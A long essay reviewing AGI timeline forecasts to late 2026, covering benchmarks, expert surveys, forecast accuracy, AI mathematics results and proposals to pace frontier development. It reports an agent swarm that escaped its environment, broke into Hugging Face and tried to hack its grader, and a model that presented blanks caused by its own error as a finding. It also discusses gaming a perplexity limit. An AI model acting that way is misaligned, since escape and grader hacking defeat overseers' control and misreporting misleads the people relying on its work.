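Entrants using open models have also caught up. The winning score in the foundation's contest on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with one graphics card and no internet access. It learned each game by writing confirmed rules and rejected guesses into files, without any training on the test games. This weakens the idea that models need to change their weights to learn something new. However, Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices, so it took a good deal of human ingenuity.

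A test like this can show that machines lack an ability people have, but machines that solve every puzzle may still lack abilities the puzzles don't require. LeCun said in April that almost no AI agents could predict the outcomes of their actions. Astra now does this in unfamiliar games, though he expects current methods to succeed at predictable problems such as games with fixed rules.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which use explicit rules to describe how things work. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact logical rules for each game, which Marcus (2026) called "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He doubted that Astra would do as well on open-ended real-world tasks, and said the key unknown was how robust its new ability was. But if Astra does have what Marcus thought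 was missing, that is a reason to expect AGI sooner. His latest forecast is also compatible with AGI in 2029. He told a Dubai conference in December 2026 that AGI would not arrive in 2027, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

The critics' claims about pre-training have held up better. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that adding data and chips had failed to produce AGI, and Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, said that pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization". Much of the progress since has come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software. But the critics' claims tell us little about when AGI will arrive, because no leading company relies on pre-training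 alone. In Communications of the ACM, Marcus described reasoning models as attempts to rescue language models from their inherent limitations. If every successful fix counts as a departure from pre-training, no result could disprove the claim that pre-training was inadequate, and nobody can infer from that claim how many more fixes AGI needs.

The same ambiguity affects a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A respondent could think this and still expect new approaches to produce AGI by 2032.

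### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will keep improving. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy. They distinguish inventing AI methods, which is the progress benchmarks mostly measure, from building products with those methods and from the slow process of getting people and organisations to adopt the products.

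Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory around the flow of work and retrained the staff, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following a similar path. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

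Where AI's mistakes can kill people, it makes sense to adopt it slowly. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its correct predictions came too late to be useful. Driverless cars have also spread slowly. Google began its project in 2009, and sixteen years later its successor, Waymo, had about 2,000 cars on the road, in a country with 280 million registered vehicles. That may reflect the technology's limits as well as caution, because Waymo's cars drive only in chosen areas and sometimes need help from remote staff.

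People who expect faster change reply that AGI would not require the rebuilding that electric motors required of factories, because a system that can do whatever a remote employee does can use the same email account, documents and meetings. The revenue of frontier AI companies is also growing very fast, which seems inconsistent with the claim that slow customers are holding the technology up. On the other hand, Marcus said in Dubai that about 90% of companies investing in AI had seen no return. Both could be true, because customers often pay for a tool well before they have reorganised their work around it.

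Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of this in a September 2025 guide to their essay. They argued that counting everyone who has tried a chatbot exaggerates how fast AI is spreading, because very few ChatGPT users had taken up the more capable reasoning models nearly a year after their release.

A more serious difficulty is that AI companies use their own models. Anthropic's engineers can start using a new model without persuading a hospital board or waiting for a regulator, and METR judged that AI was already speeding up the company's research. Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay AGI if the feedback loop runs inside a few companies. It could also mean that the public notices little until very capable systems exist.

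Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with members of Kokotajlo's group. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and they agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it soon. They still disagree, largely about whether that will happen, and the history of electricity cannot settle that question.

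### What research cannot hurry

The argument from bottlenecks starts with some simple arithmetic, known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does a share p of a research project s times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. Then

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding and analysis take 60% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes 40%, making the coding and analysis 20 times faster makes the whole project 2.3 times faster. Even if AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times faster, because the experiments would still take just as long.

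Chips are the most obvious bottleneck in AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a study which found that the biggest past improvements in algorithms depended on large increases in computing to develop and test them. Medicine has harder limits, since some trials must follow patients for years. Data can be slow to gather too. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, whose paper IT之家 compares with LeCun's views, thinks AI will have to run simulations in virtual environments to acquire physical intuition.

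Judgement may be another bottleneck. Fortune (2026), reporting from Davos in January, describes coming up with important new conjectures as "much harder" than proving other people's. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's proofs, but nobody can quickly check whether a question was worth asking. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. This suggests that progress depends more on existing knowledge than on the number of clever people, though more researchers might have established that knowledge sooner.

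The main reply is that an AI with good research taste would need fewer and smaller experiments, so the 40% in the example could fall. Physical experiments also matter much less for building AGI than for using it to cure diseases, because most AI experiments run on computers. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before shows that bottlenecks have not prevented a substantial acceleration. But a doubling is still below the example's limit of 2.5, so it does not refute the argument. A much larger acceleration in 2027, without a matching increase in chips, would be far stronger evidence against it.

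Money could also become a bottleneck. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that in five years companies could build computing clusters costing $1 trillion, which is probably close to the most the American economy could sustain. Growth in computing would then slow, and so would the progress that depends on it. If AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030, the chance of it arriving in any given year would start to fall. A forecaster can therefore think AGI quite likely by 2030 and still give a large probability to the 2040s or later.

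### LEAP's dates for AGI

LEAP's most recent dates come from its eighth survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance of it by 2047.

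The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall forecast:

- by 2039, 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 0.80 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 0.80 × 75% = 60%

The overall probability reaches 50% around 2057, so the panel's median date is later than the one people usually quote. But the same figures give a one-in-five chance of AGI, under a demanding definition, within about thirteen years, so a government that planned only for the 2050s would be ignoring a good part of the forecast.

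Asking when panellists will agree makes the dates harder to interpret, because experts might take years to accept that a system qualifies. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, had to revise its report on LEAP's first results because of a mistake over questions framed this way. The survey also closed before the release of GPT-6 Astra and METR's findings at Anthropic. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the panel's experts had earlier substantially underestimated progress on a programming benchmark.

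Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. They also find that only about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a panellist whose middle date is 2050 may therefore think 2035 quite possible.

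Many LEAP panellists seem to hold something like the normal-technology view, judging by their answers to other questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity by 2040, as a technology of the century. They gave another 35% to the two higher levels of importance combined, which the survey illustrates with agriculture and the rise of humans. Among experts who had also answered in 2025, the share who chose the electricity level as the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

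### The 2023 survey and its two questions

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers about human-level AI for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

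These answers cannot both be right, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible, ignoring whether anyone would adopt it, so slow adoption by institutions does not explain the 69-year gap. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not peculiar to one survey.

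Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they note two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

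A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach a given level, such as 50%. The others estimated the probability for a given number of years ahead, such as 20.

| What the researchers estimated in 2023 | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, naming the years | 17 |
| Every task, both groups combined | 24 |
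| Every task, naming the probability | 34 |
| Every occupation, both groups combined | 93 |

One group's answer put the same event twice as far away as the other's. Most respondents probably had no date in mind before they were asked, and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers in 2023 were very uncertain and took human-level AI seriously as a possibility within decades. It is weak evidence for the specific date of 2047, and even weaker evidence for 2116.

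The forecasts can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the predicted date for AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for it to be able to automate every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The same researchers might give different dates today.

Grace and colleagues also asked what would happen after machines could do every task. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty. Yet the median researcher also gave about an even chance that a feedback loop in research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Many researchers apparently found the argument for an intelligence explosion plausible but didn't expect one to happen quickly.

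## How past forecasts have fared, and why the dates still differ

Many forecasts about AI in 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, and most underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly the only people who overestimated it. The result favors Todd's own view, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he reports that his forecasts also underestimated progress.

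### Forecasts against results

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median LEAP expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
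| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd forecast higher scores on both than most people did. He did not expect 97% on FrontierMath until 2030.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who adds two points a year expects 8% two years later, while someone who keeps doubling expects 16%. (The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%.)

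The LEAP experts also seem to have relied on an old trend. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when their survey opened in April 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December takes 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which is METR's original doubling time and was already out of date. The experts also gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Even at the old pace, the horizon would grow from the May figure to eight hours by about March 2027.

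People did better when they looked only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

*AI 2027* erred slightly in the other direction. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the real pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures one includes and how one combines them. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed a year after publication would have come after 13 to 17 months. Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario's worst error was about how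 much the public would care about AI. It also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

These grades are less reliable than they look, because the group grades its own forecasts and some of the grades depend on judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace their 2025 model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error. Still, a scenario that many readers took for science fiction has been closer to events than the median superforecaster's predictions.

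### Company leaders and early 2027

Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest. That didn't happen, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written that November. Todd suggests that when a company leader says six months, people should expect six to eighteen months.

In March 2025 Anthropic made a bigger prediction. It told the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner's in most disciplines. To make this testable, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said such a system should be able to do virtually all of the following without people: AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July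 2027, the prediction has failed.

Redwood also estimated the intermediate progress that Anthropic's forecast implied. By September 2026, AI should have been making research engineers about five times faster and usually completing engineering tasks that take a person many months. By December, it should have fully automated research engineering. The real figures are far lower, so Anthropic will probably miss its forecast. Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift at 2x in August, and METR estimated in November that the best 50% horizon was about a working week.

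But Redwood underestimated the pace of progress. It gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance, partly because the trend at the time pointed to a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. Models reached the 3-hour 80% horizon in May and had more than doubled the 16-hour 50% horizon by November, though on METR's newer tasks. A forecast midway between Anthropic's and Redwood's would have been more accurate than either. If Todd's correction also holds for longer forecasts, which nobody has tested, a prediction made in March 2025 for two years ahead should come true between early 2027 and early 2031.

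### Mathematics in 2026

The largest miss came from AI researchers. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 who had published at leading conferences were asked when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP's experts were less pessimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that it would happen soon, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

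That same month, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, but Olympiad problems have known answers, so Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that success there didn't guarantee success in research. The research results followed in 2026:

- In May 2026 OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry that had been open since 1946, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) describes.
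- In August an early version of GPT-6 Astra produced ten new results. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026) lists a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and the first improvement since 1978 to a general limit on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions.
- In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.
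- In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, appeared in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that it came by way of Claude.

A company can publish its successes and omit its failures. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems its model had failed to solve in August. A fairer method is to count how many problems have been solved from lists that mathematicians drew up beforehand. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) did this in mid-August with five such lists, including Hilbert's and the Millennium problems, and found that three problems had been solved with AI that year. Navier–Stokes and Riemann were solved later, so unreported failures can't explain these results.

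This result refutes the claim that language models can only recombine what people already know, at least in mathematics. It also discredits the researchers' dates. In 2023, in the same series of surveys, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, several years before the date they later gave for solving a famous open problem. They evidently regarded such a problem as one of the last things AI would manage. AI solved one while still failing at ordinary office work, so they were wrong about the order as well as the dates. Solving a Millennium problem therefore doesn't show that AGI has arrived.

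The critics' best reply is that mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check a proof. This is a fair reply from those who made an exception for mathematics beforehand, as LeCun did, but a weak one from those who said AI couldn't do original mathematics.

### The economy and whole jobs

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. This is good evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, since a cheap system that could do nearly all desk work would be displacing staff in large numbers unless adoption were extremely slow. But it is poor evidence about what will happen by 2029, because AI revenue is small relative to the economy. Revenue of $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of America's roughly $30 trillion annual output, and could keep multiplying for a couple of years before it showed clearly in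 national statistics.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) offer a more direct explanation of why high test scores have changed so little. They gave models tasks from their own organisation and marked the output as they would an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the blanks as a finding about the models it was testing. Work like that saves an employer little, because someone has to find and fix the mistake.

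But once a model meets every requirement, the employer can hand the task over completely. Epoch has already partly automated the production of its basic charts. Economic effects may therefore arrive in jumps, task by task, and little change in the labour market in 2026 is weak evidence about what follows.

AI also still fails at most paid freelance projects, but it is improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of such projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out and 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a system could pass them all without being able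 to do anyone's whole job.

### Two tests of research judgment

The strongest evidence for caution comes from a test of judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell a good proposal for AI safety research from a poor one. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored them again. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals with confident scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Almost every model scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the leaders on other tests. When Sarah Wang reran the test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other newer models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance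 on TASTE*, November 2026).

The test is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. A reader of *TASTE* also objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models used few tokens and had no web search. Fable 5 scored 60% on all 92 pairs but 69% on the 74 whose proposals answered different research questions, so it must have got only about four of the other 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. If so, the models apply a consistent standard that differs from the researchers', which developers might find easier to fix than an inability to judge.

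A different test gave nearly the opposite result. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models worked on eight AI research problems, choosing experiments and interpreting the results while a separate AI wrote all the code. Human experts worked under the same conditions. A model scores 2x if it reaches the same result as the best expert with half the computing. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Among leading models, the score had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

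Both tests could be right. In *TasteVal* the problem is fixed and each experiment returns a score, so a Researcher soon learns whether an idea was good. In *TASTE* ideas can be judged only by other people's opinions. Much of AI research resembles *TasteVal*, and that resemblance favours short forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that skill at choosing experiments on eight quickly scored problems carries over to the work of a frontier lab, which is what the two camps disagree about.

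### How people who agree on the evidence end up twenty years apart

The dates differ partly because forecasters define AGI differently. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, requires AGI to have general robotic abilities but doesn't require it to carry out long projects, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out. In February 2026, its forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Someone forecasting when AI could do remote work could reasonably think that date too late, because remote work doesn't require robotics, or too early, because it can involve long projects.

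Forecasts differ even when they use the same definition of AGI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023 Samotsvety, another group of superforecasters, used the same definition and gave about a 25% chance by 2029. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and Samotsvety's members had a special interest in AI, so the groups had different information and probably different temperaments.

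The rest of the gap comes from what people expect to happen after AI automates coding. Suppose two forecasters agree on every result so far, and both expect a leading lab to have an Automated Coder in mid-2028. The years in this table are invented, but people on each side could defend them.

| Stage | Shorter view | Longer view |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2028 |
| AI matches the best AI researchers | 1 year later | 7 years later |
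| AI matches professionals in the last remote occupation | 1 year later | 10 years later |
| The price falls far enough and experts agree that it is AGI | at once | 5 years later |
| AGI | mid-2030 | mid-2050 |

The seven years reflect a belief that judgment will improve slowly, as the *TASTE* results suggest, and that a chip shortage will delay experiments. The ten years reflect doubts about whether success on tests carries over to jobs where it takes years to learn whether the work was good. In the shorter view, AI researchers would quickly remove both obstacles. A definition like LEAP's, which covers every occupation, price and the panel's agreement, adds time to the longer total at each of the last two stages.

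This also explains how a forecaster can be badly surprised by a benchmark result yet hardly change a long-range forecast. LEAP asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, and the experts' average rose by only 0.2. Faster progress in mathematics and coding shortens all of the later stages if AI research is mostly coding and quick experiments, but none of them if the remaining obstacles all lie outside those subjects.

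### What would change people's minds

Anthropic's prediction can be checked in July 2027. After METR's findings at Anthropic, Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved up the dates they gave in August, and in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* all of them expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A miss of a few months wouldn't mean much. But if labs still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028, and progress is no more than about twice as fast as it was before AI began to help, the feedback loop will be weaker than they think. If there is no Automated Coder by 2030, their approach will have failed more generally, because even Halstead, who lowered the model's odds, put the chance at 60% before METR's findings.

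On the other side, the most useful observation would be AI outperforming people on open-ended research projects that take a month. In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters for the chance that AI progress would triple in speed for a two-year period before 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI had first outperformed people on month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Excellent scores on day-long tasks would have changed neither group's forecast much. With so few respondents, the figures are only suggestive.

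Tasks that take a person a working month are about two doublings beyond METR's November horizon. Models would reach that length in mid-2027 at the current pace, or in early 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Those dates are for tasks that a program can score, so testing models on open-ended projects would still require experts to judge the results.

Progress on judgment and on whole jobs can be tracked separately. If models matched researchers on a larger version of *TASTE* by the end of 2027, the case for longer timelines would lose its best current evidence. If scores were still near chance at the end of 2028, with coding already automated, that case would be much stronger. Scores on the Remote Labor Index need to double only once a year to pass 50% in the first half of 2028. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* gave a 50% chance that by mid-2028 AI would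 be able to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter and website without help.

GDP and employment will probably change last. If AI passes these tests by 2030 and employment still hasn't changed, that will support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of slow adoption, but it won't show that AGI is far off.

Agreement about AI research wouldn't end the wider argument. In METR's pilot, specialists and superforecasters also estimated the chances of extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year. The specialists gave each event at least an 18% chance, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap did not close even when both groups were told to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times faster.

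## The case for slowing development by international agreement

Supporters of an international slowdown argue that AGI may be near, that nobody yet knows how to keep it under human control, and that no company or country can slow down alone without letting a rival pass it. Even a modest chance that AGI is near matters, because governments take years to negotiate an arms treaty. The LEAP panel's forecasts imply roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039.

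The evidence for the second premise comes partly from the companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved monitoring or alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. The incident is good evidence that safeguards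 fail, though his timetable is a guess.

On the third premise, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In that case, promises to slow down are worthless without penalties. But some lab leaders say they would gladly slow down if their rivals did. If they mean it, they race only because they expect others to, and reliable inspections might be enough to stop them. Nobody knows which of these cases describes the US and Chinese governments.

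### How far the proposals go

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for years that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It sets limits on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model:

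- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without permission.

DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1, so the treaty would ban new training on the scale of a model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a track record of solving alignment problems over several years.

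The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits ineffective. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. A single invention can also cause a large drop at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

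The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a plan that allows more development. In this scenario, called Plan A, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its members have since moved their forecasts earlier, so by their estimates the two governments would now need to delay superintelligence by more than ten years to reach 2040.

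Amodei wants less than either group. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He favours pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances. Under his proposal, outside evaluators would work inside each company, democratic countries would coordinate on standards and speed, and the United States would seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

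Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and that America's lead over China is far shorter. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate either Plan A or a halt like MIRI's. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

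Amodei is more optimistic about alignment and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Even Amodei's more modest plan therefore needs either China's cooperation or export controls strict enough to lengthen the American lead considerably.

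Amodei's first voluntary step is also small. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants a complete stop and finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away, in which case the waits would add up to twelve weeks. Anthropic calls the step an experiment, and it at least tests whether a lab can follow such a rule.

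"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask for a slowdown, and developing the tools would not commit anyone to using them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signatures, and the number soon passed 1,300, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. Amodei was among those who signed. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could sign too, since inspection methods take time to develop and cost little compared with a pause.

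### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting AI capability itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same name, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is about right if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone independent does.

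Pachocki suggested perplexity as the main yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, before reinforcement learning. For a text of N words,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each word that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity. Labs would promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

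Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would push labs towards more of that training, which brings its own alignment problems. Labs could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, and could game the measure.

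Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how easily a limit on perplexity could be gamed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If a model never outputs the letter Z, it gives every word containing one a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would spot that trick, but they could miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think reinforcement learning on existing models might be enough to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could get round the limit.

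They still support the limit, if an independent body applies it, because it would slow one source of progress and labs could add other rules later. That seems reasonable as a first step, but a limit that doesn't cover reinforcement learning would do little to restrict the training that has recently driven much of AI's progress.

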